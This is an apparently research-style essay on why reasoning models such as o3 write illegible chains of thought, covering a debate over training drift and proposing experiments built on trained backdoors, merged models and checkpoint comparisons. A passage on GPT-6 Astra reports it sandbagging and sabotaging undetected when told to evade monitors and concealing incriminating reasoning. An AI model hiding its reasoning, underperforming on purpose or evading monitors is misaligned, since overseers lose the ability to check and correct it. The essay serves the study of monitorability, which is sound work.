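Schoen argues that reinforcement learning for correct answers will change how a model uses words unless developers act to prevent it. Besides o3, he cites R1-Zero's mixed languages and poor readability, and the gibberish that Meta had to filter out. He worries that people who monitor a model will miss things if familiar words have changed meaning unnoticed. He doesn't claim that models will invent a whole new language, or that all of them will fall into loops.

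nostalgebraist thinks that rewards for correct answers leave the wording largely open, so that it can go various ways depending on the starting model and messy details of training. If reasoning like o3's were the default, another developer should have produced it with a simple method and little concern for readability. R1-Zero was close to that experiment, and nostalgebraist recalls its reasoning as much more legible than o3's.

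1a3orn largely agrees, but adds that GPT-5 and its successors should not count as separate evidence, because they come from the same company and probably share data or methods with o3, so their oddities may have a single origin. 1a3orn also looked at hundreds of chains of thought from models such as Ling, MiniMax and DeepSeek, and found no unintelligible text that seemed to arise naturally. 1a3orn says that new jargon such as "watchers" isn't a new language, and that even children can quickly invent more of it. Schoen replied that nobody was claiming it was a new language, and that the changes in o3's vocabulary went well beyond giving a few words a more formal sense.

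Claude was the main test case. For some time, its readable reasoning looked like good evidence against Schoen's view, because Anthropic had said it no longer trained recent models directly on their chains of thought. nostalgebraist suggested that these models had picked up a readable style by imitating their predecessors and then kept it. It later emerged that Anthropic had accidentally exposed some of the reasoning to the reward function, and Schoen argued that this was a more likely cause of the readable style.

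nostalgebraist was not convinced. The accident affected only some episodes, and the grader had no instructions about what to do with the reasoning. OpenAI had trained o3 on the wording of its reasoning deliberately, and by Schoen's own account that made the text worse. Schoen answered that these were different kinds of pressure and there was no reason to expect the same effect from both.

nostalgebraist also made a more general complaint. If a model's reasoning is hard to read, Schoen can count it as evidence for drift. If it is easy to read, he can say that the developer must have used a countermeasure, which outsiders usually can't check. No observation of a particular model would then count against him.

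How serious this is depends on how common countermeasures are, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that if drift is the default, a model has a 10% chance of staying readable without countermeasures and always stays readable with them. If drift is not the default, suppose the chance is 90% either way. When 80% of developers use countermeasures, the probability of a readable model under the drift view is

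0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

This is so close to 0.9 that even ten readable models, if they were independent, would favour nostalgebraist's view by a factor of only about 2.5. If only 20% of developers use countermeasures, the probability falls to 0.28, and the same ten models would favour it by a factor of more than 100,000. The strength of the evidence from readable models therefore depends on how many developers use countermeasures, and hardly any have published enough to tell.

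Schoen's view can be tested, but only on models whose training is known. R1-Zero comes closest, because DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers and format. In Jose's study it scored 4.59 for illegibility, against 4.30 for R1, whose training included countermeasures. nostalgebraist notes that, taken at face value, these scores suggest the countermeasures had little effect. But R1's score fell by almost half when it was run on a better host, so the gap between the two models isn't reliable.

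Schoen had a similar complaint about the other side. He objected that explaining each case of strange text by its own fault in training works only after the fact and can't predict the next case. He compared this to adding epicycles, the extra circles ancient astronomers used to make their models of the planets fit what they observed. He also asked what evidence would change his opponents' minds. The exchange ended when he and nostalgebraist both gave up on it.

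The checkpoints are good evidence that o3's reasoning text drifted, or changed in some more useful way, during training. They all come from one training run, so they can't show that this happens by default. nostalgebraist's comparison across companies is broader, but it relies largely on a personal reading of models whose training is mostly secret.

### GPT-5 and its successors

"Redwood" and the blocks of dots appeared in GPT-5's reasoning, but Schoen describes the text of OpenAI's newer models as much closer to the polite, readable English of an assistant. This makes him suspect that something in their training put pressure on the wording. OpenAI reports that reasoning about graders and oversight nevertheless continued to increase during more recent training runs.

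nostalgebraist sees a family resemblance outside the chain of thought too. One version of GPT-5.2 often announced in its replies how it was going to handle a tense conversation, for example by promising to say something gently but firmly. In nostalgebraist's view, OpenAI's models overlearn certain phrases and then use them indiscriminately. If so, "vantage" and "illusions" could be the most extreme result of a general weakness in OpenAI's training, and the explanation need not have anything to do with reasoning in particular.

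The next clear change was in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents it as a combination of GPT-5.2-Codex's coding ability with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. Apollo's measurements, which thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, quotes from the card, include an earlier version of GPT-5.2:

| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | About one token in |
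|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

The share fell slightly after GPT-5, then rose about 46-fold between two closely related models. Such a sudden jump suggests that OpenAI changed something in the training, though a habit that reward reinforces can also spread quickly once it is established. Schoen says his opponents' explanations could not have predicted this result. nostalgebraist replied that a new oddity in an OpenAI model was just what one would expect, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards.

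Most of the foreign words probably don't come from a breakdown, since they often fit the sentence. But they are linked with repetitive reasoning, so loops did not end with o3. A model already stuck in a loop may be less constrained in its choice of language, or long, difficult problems may encourage both loops and foreign words. The finding gives no evidence of two conflicting tendencies, unless the choice between English and Chinese counts as a conflict.

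With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the concern shifted from odd wording to missing content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning in text that looked unrelated.

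This makes deliberate concealment more credible for current models than it was for o3, since poor control was one of the main reasons to doubt it. But it doesn't make concealment a better explanation of strange text, because a model that can leave out an incriminating sentence doesn't need to hide it among words like "illusions". The tests also mostly measured what Astra can do when told to evade a monitor. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

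## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test the six explanations by deleting the strange text, following it through training, or changing the conditions that might produce it. In the table, predictions in italics come from 1a3orn, and the others are inferences from each explanation.

| Explanation | Deleting the text | Change over training | Conflicting cues | Practice on conflict cases | Weakening one tendency |
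|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New language | *Large loss of accuracy* | Grows as it improves results | No special effect | No special effect | No special effect |
| Spandrel | *Little or no loss* | Grows while it accompanies success | More only if the cues resemble situations where reward built the habit | Can persist if answers stay correct | No special effect |
| Context refresh | *Some loss, or lower pass@k* | Grows on problems where the model gets stuck | More if the conflict leaves the model stuck | Fades if the model gets stuck less | Fades if the model gets stuck less |
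| Deliberate obfuscation | Loss if the text carries hidden reasoning | Grows if training punishes readable reasoning | More only if the model has something to hide | Fades only if the motive to hide does | Fades only if the motive to hide does |
| Natural drift | Loss at first, but *no cost to penalising the strange wording* | Wanders, differently in each run | No special effect | No special effect | No special effect |
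| Conflicting shards | Little or no loss | *No huge increase from this cause alone* | *More* | *Fades* | Stops |

The last three columns are the most useful for testing the clash view. The context-refresh explanation makes similar predictions there, because a conflict could leave a model stuck and a stuck model might write filler. Deleting the filler can distinguish the two, since performance should drop if the filler was helping. The new-language and natural-drift explanations both predict a drop at first, because in both the model is reasoning in the strange words. They differ on whether it could reason just as well in plain English.

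### Two cues the model has never seen together

Outsiders can't reconstruct o3's rewards, but they can train two opposed tendencies into a small model themselves. Word problems with numerical answers would be suitable, as long as no answer is a multiple of ten. If the correct answer to one of them is 347, the experiment would work like this:

1. Choose three short, harmless phrases as cues X, Y and Z.
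2. Train the model by reinforcement learning on problems with one cue or none. Under X, reward it for rounding the answer up to the next ten, 350. Under Y, reward it for rounding down to 340. Do the same under Z. Without a cue, reward the exact answer.
3. Check that each tendency depends on its cue.
4. Give the model new problems that contain both X and Y. Give it the same problems with Y and Z, and again with Y written twice.
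5. Count loops, odd words and changes of answer separately in each group.

X and Y conflict because the answer can't be both 350 and 340. Y and Z agree, but are just as unfamiliar a pair. Writing Y twice is a control that strengthens one cue without adding a second tendency. It is needed because a strong enough push in a single direction can make a model's text incoherent, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.6.

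If strange text increases only when X and Y appear together, that would be good evidence for a clash. If it increases as much when Y appears with Z, the likely cause is unfamiliarity. If it increases as much when Y appears twice, the likely cause is the strength of the cue. If X and Y together produce no extra strange text, that would count against the clash view, at least for tendencies as simple as rounding. Researchers would then need to try tendencies closer to those in o3's tests, such as admitting a mistake and concealing it.

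In step 3, researchers need to measure how often the model rounds up both on problems with X and on problems without it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) points out that a model may learn to produce a behaviour all the time instead of in response to its cue. A model that rounds up on 98% of problems with X has not learned the right tendency if it also rounds up on 97% of problems without X.

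Work on backdoors suggests that this part of the experiment is feasible. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger. Researchers usually study backdoors as a security threat, but in *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained useful ones, such as refusing harmful requests or adopting a friendly style. For each behaviour, they used 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without. Across four models, the behaviours appeared 97% of the time with the trigger and less than 2% without it. Two of the models needed only 10 to 20 examples with the trigger.

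Li and colleagues trained their models on examples of the desired responses, whereas shard theory is mainly about tendencies that reward has strengthened. A few examples could still help at the start of training with reward, since a model that never rounds up by chance would never earn the reward for it. But the training method could affect the result. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven variants of the training for each quirk. What they found inside the models depended strongly on the training, so it would be sensible to repeat the two-cue experiment with more than one method.

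A simple program could do all the scoring, which would avoid the disagreements between graders described in *What counts as illegible reasoning?*. It could count a loop whenever a word or phrase appears ten times in a row, and an odd word whenever the model uses a word far more often than it does with one cue. It could measure alternation by counting how often the stated answer switches between 340 and 350. Researchers should also run every group on the same machine to avoid the hosting problem found in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*.

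The three scores need to stay separate because they bear on different claims. If only alternation increased, the experiment would be evidence that conflicting tendencies cause answer thrashing, but not that they cause "marinade".

### How many prompts the experiment needs

Suppose 2% of the chains of thought contain a loop when the cues agree, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 6% when they conflict. They want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of prompts needed in each group is approximately

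n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With rates of 0.02 and 0.06, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0564) / 0.0016 ≈ 370

Researchers would expect about 7 loops in one group and 22 in the other. The three groups would need about 1,100 prompts in total, which is easy with a small model. Testing three separate scores gives three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level by three to allow for this raises the requirement to about 500 prompts per group.

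These numbers come from only one trained model. Another training run might produce a model that handles the same conflict differently, so training a few more models from different random seeds would be more useful than testing the first model on a thousand more prompts.

The same approach is impractical for very rare events such as answer thrashing. At Anthropic's estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 transcripts, a study would need about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Detecting a threefold increase would take about 78,000 in each group.

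Starting from cases that have already been found takes much less work. A developer could match transcripts that contain thrashing with transcripts without thrashing from equally hard problems, then check how often the answer key was wrong in each set. If faulty keys affect 1% of the ordinary transcripts and 10% of those with thrashing, about 100 transcripts in each set would be enough to detect the difference.

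Researchers could also replay a known episode from just before the thrashing begins, where thrashing is much more likely than in a new transcript. If it occurs in 30% of the replays and an edit to the network reduces this to 10%, about 60 replays with the edit and 60 without it would be enough to detect the difference. The result would apply only to that episode, so researchers would have to repeat the test on several others.

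### Models with several triggers

Some existing models contain the tendencies needed for a two-cue test. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, trained eight backdoors into versions of the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. The backdoors included opposed pairs: French and German, positive and negative descriptions, and upper and lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The researchers tested the triggers one at a time, so the obvious next step is to put the upper-case and lower-case triggers in the same prompt. A program could score the result by checking the case of the letters, but the outputs would need to be longer than the original 25 tokens to show most loops.

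Another model, Gaperon-8B, has had separate French and German triggers since its original training. But according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the German trigger gave inconsistent results because the model had seen little German. This makes the pair less suitable, since the model could fail when given both triggers just because its German is poor.

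A model can learn several backdoors with little effect on how well each one works. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), three triggers trained together had success rates within about 2% of their rates when trained separately. This doesn't show what happens when two of these cued tendencies are active at once.

Li and colleagues came closer to testing this when they trained all four of their behaviours into the same model. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, all four still worked almost perfectly. In Gemma 2, the behaviour that unlocked restricted answers became much less reliable, while the other three still worked. It was already the weakest of the four in Gemma when trained alone, at 82%. The researchers conclude that stronger behaviours can suppress weaker ones.

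The Gemma result, like the familiar-name features in Claude, is evidence that trained tendencies can compete, but not that competition causes incoherence. Li and colleagues measured only whether each behaviour appeared. They also don't make clear whether the triggers were used together in one prompt or only in the same model.

### Merged models

Merging models is a more forceful way to combine tendencies that were never trained together. Researchers take several specialist models trained from the same base model, average the changes that training made to their parameters, and add some or all of that average to the base model's parameters. The merged model receives no further training, so it has no chance to learn to resolve conflicts between the tendencies.

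A merged model can perform much worse than any of the models it was made from. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 merges, seven of which fell far below the base model. One of the seven combined a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist that each solved more than 80% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the merged model solved 22%.

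At first this looks like a clash between opposed training, but the details don't fit that explanation well. Lee and colleagues measured interference, which for each parameter is the variance of the changes made by the different specialists. If one specialist raises a parameter by 3 units and the other lowers it by 3, the interference is

(3² + 3²)/2 − 0² = 9

If one raises it by 6 and the other leaves it alone, the interference is the same:

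(6² + 0²)/2 − 3² = 9

The specialists push in opposite directions only in the first case. A score based on total interference flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the 15 harmless ones. Measures of how often the specialists pushed in opposite directions tended to point to the wrong merges.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, also found that conflicts between parameter changes were a poor predictor of which merges would fail. Incompatible internal representations predicted failure much better. When they merged eight versions of Qwen2.5-7B by simple averaging, accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but accuracy at identifying what pronouns refer to fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Other merging methods had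 trouble with the same tasks.

Two tendencies might be incompatible because the network represents the situations they apply to differently, even if training did not push its parameters in opposite directions. Averaging two very different internal states could produce a state that the later layers can't use for either task. This resembles the explanation in which conflicting tendencies push a network outside its usual range.

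A bad merge affects the model in every situation, whereas a clash should occur only when both tendencies are active. The evidence from merges therefore supports damage from fine-tuning as an explanation for o3 at least as well as it supports a conflict between two tendencies. Both papers also define collapse by test scores, which would be low whether a model repeated itself, wrote nonsense or gave fluent wrong answers.

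Researchers could still run a version of the two-cue experiment by merging models. They could train one model to round up and another to round down, merge them, and count loops and odd words in the merged model's reasoning. As a control, they could merge two separately trained models that both round down. If the first merge produced more strange text, that would suggest that the opposition itself matters.

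### Stored knowledge against the prompt

Researchers could also avoid training by using facts a model already knows. For example, they could ask it for the capital of Australia after giving it a passage that wrongly names Sydney. The tendency to recall Canberra would compete with the tendency to follow the passage. A passage that names Canberra would be a control in which the two tendencies agree. A passage about an invented country would show the effect of unfamiliar information when the model has no stored fact that conflicts with it. The Stroop test has a similar design, with matching words and colours as its control.

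A model might avoid the conflict by following a simple rule, such as always answering from the passage. Researchers could make this less likely by varying how well known the fact is and how trustworthy the passage seems. Under the clash view, strange text should be most common when the model gives each answer about half the time. Clear reasoning in those cases would count against the view.

### Testing checkpoints during training

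The two-cue model also allows a cleaner comparison than the one between o3's checkpoints before and after safety training. Researchers could teach the model to round up under X, save several checkpoints, and only then teach it to round down under Y. They would give every checkpoint the same prompts at the same sampling temperature, since *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* found that raising the temperature was enough to increase nonsense.

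If conflicting tendencies cause the strange text, there should be little of it until the second stage of training, when it should jump on prompts that contain both cues. A steady rise during the first stage would be evidence against this explanation, because the model would not yet have learned the opposing tendency.

A jump in loops during the second stage could also be ordinary damage from further training. To check this, researchers could take a second copy of the model after the first stage and train it for the same number of steps on harmless text in an unfamiliar style. If loops became just as common in this copy, the jump would not favor the clash view over ordinary damage. This control would be especially useful for studying o3, whose safety training added new rules and may also have added an unfamiliar style.

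Deleting the text at each checkpoint and measuring the change in accuracy could show whether it later becomes useful. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 22 checkpoints of Qwen3 models trained with GRPO. The researchers measured accuracy on mathematics problems with the chain of thought intact, randomised, emptied or replaced with filler. They excluded three checkpoints from the main comparison because the models ignored the chain of thought when forced to answer. Such a model would lose no accuracy even if the deleted text had once been useful, so researchers need to check for this before they call any text useless.

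### Deleting the text and retraining

In reply to *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Biddulph proposed fine-tuning the model on its own chains of thought, with the illegible tokens removed, paired with its original answers. Unlike the original deletion test, this would let the model adapt to the missing text.

Biddulph also suggests replacing the illegible tokens with dots, in case the model benefits from having filler there. Several copies of the model would then be useful:

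| Text used for retraining | What a lasting loss would suggest |
|---|---|
| Unedited | The retraining itself is harmful |
| Strange text deleted | The strange text was useful |
| Strange text replaced with dots | The particular words mattered |
| Strange text translated into plain English | The strange wording was better, or the translation was poor |

The unedited copy matters because any retraining could cause a small loss. Jose mentions earlier work in which accuracy fell by about 3% to 4% when researchers retrained a model on paraphrased reasoning. The commenter who predicts a loss of at most 3% from deletion thinks it could be less than 1% if researchers carefully choose what to remove.

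Detecting a loss as small as a fall from 40% to 37% correct takes about 4,100 answers from each copy, by the same formula as before. Giving every copy the same questions would reduce this number somewhat. The questions also need to be hard enough for the reasoning to matter. In *Ceiling of a Task*, replacing Qwen3-32B's reasoning with filler lowered its score by only 2 percentage points on a short version of a retrieval task, but by 80 points on a version four times as long.

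A large performance loss that remained after retraining would count against a clash as the full explanation, because it would mean the text was useful. A clash might still have produced the first odd words before they became useful. If there was no loss, the text would most likely be useless, which would support a spandrel as much as a clash.

### Weakening one tendency inside the network

If a conflict causes the strange text, weakening either tendency should reduce it. Researchers could test this in the two-cue model by giving it a problem with both cues and subtracting the activity that Y adds while it works, as in the cheese edit on the maze-solving network.

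That activity might mark the presence of Y without causing the model to round down. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) describes features in language models that detected a trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the triggered behaviour. Researchers should therefore first confirm that the edit stops the model from rounding down when it sees only Y.

The edit should also leave the other tendency unchanged, which may be difficult. When Bouger and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore its German trigger, the French trigger stopped working too. Removing the backdoors for upper and lower case also suppressed the French trigger, but removing the one that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left it almost unchanged. More training on ordinary text did not suppress the triggers, so the model had not simply forgotten them. However, all the triggers were sequences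 of three rare words, and the model may have learned to ignore that pattern, so cues with different forms might be easier to separate.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the attention heads that responded to a language trigger overlapped with those that normally handled the language. The number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets was between 0.33 and 0.43. Two sets of ten heads would give these values if they shared five or six. Weakening a trigger could therefore also weaken the model's ordinary use of that language.

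Researchers would have to test X alone, Y alone and both together after each edit. The clearest support for the clash view would be a model that still rounds up under X, no longer rounds down under Y, and stops writing strange text when both are present. Strange text that continued after the tendency to round down was gone would be strong evidence against the view. A random edit of the same size should have much less effect.

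Changing the strength of one tendency gradually would provide a further test. In the earlier example with three tokens, suppose the model adds the logits of the two tendencies but first multiplies those of tendency 2 by a number w. The probability of C, the compromise token, would then be:

| Strength of tendency 2 (w) | Probability of C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 37% |
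| 3 | 12% |

C is most likely when the two tendencies are nearly balanced and less likely when either dominates. Alternation should follow a similar pattern if the model switches between tendencies. If strong internal pushes break the text without any conflict, strange text should keep increasing as w rises. A steady increase would therefore count against this version of the clash view.

### Practising the conflict

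Finally, researchers could train the model on problems with both X and Y and give it a rule for resolving the conflict, such as always rounding up. Li and colleagues similarly recommend explicit priorities for models with several triggers. Researchers would then test the model on new problems with both cues. If the clash view is right, strange text should become rarer as the model learns the rule.

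A second copy of the model should receive the same amount of extra training, but on problems with only one cue. If its strange text on problems with both cues declines as much as the first copy's, general practice explains the decline better than practice with the conflict does. If the first copy always rounded up but wrote as much strange text as before, that would also count against the clash view.

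That last result would be less decisive if the reward depended only on the answer, because the model could resolve the conflict and keep the odd words as a harmless habit. To check this, researchers could weaken the tendency to round down both before and after the practice. If the odd words stopped the first time but continued the second, a clash might have started the habit but would no longer be keeping it going.
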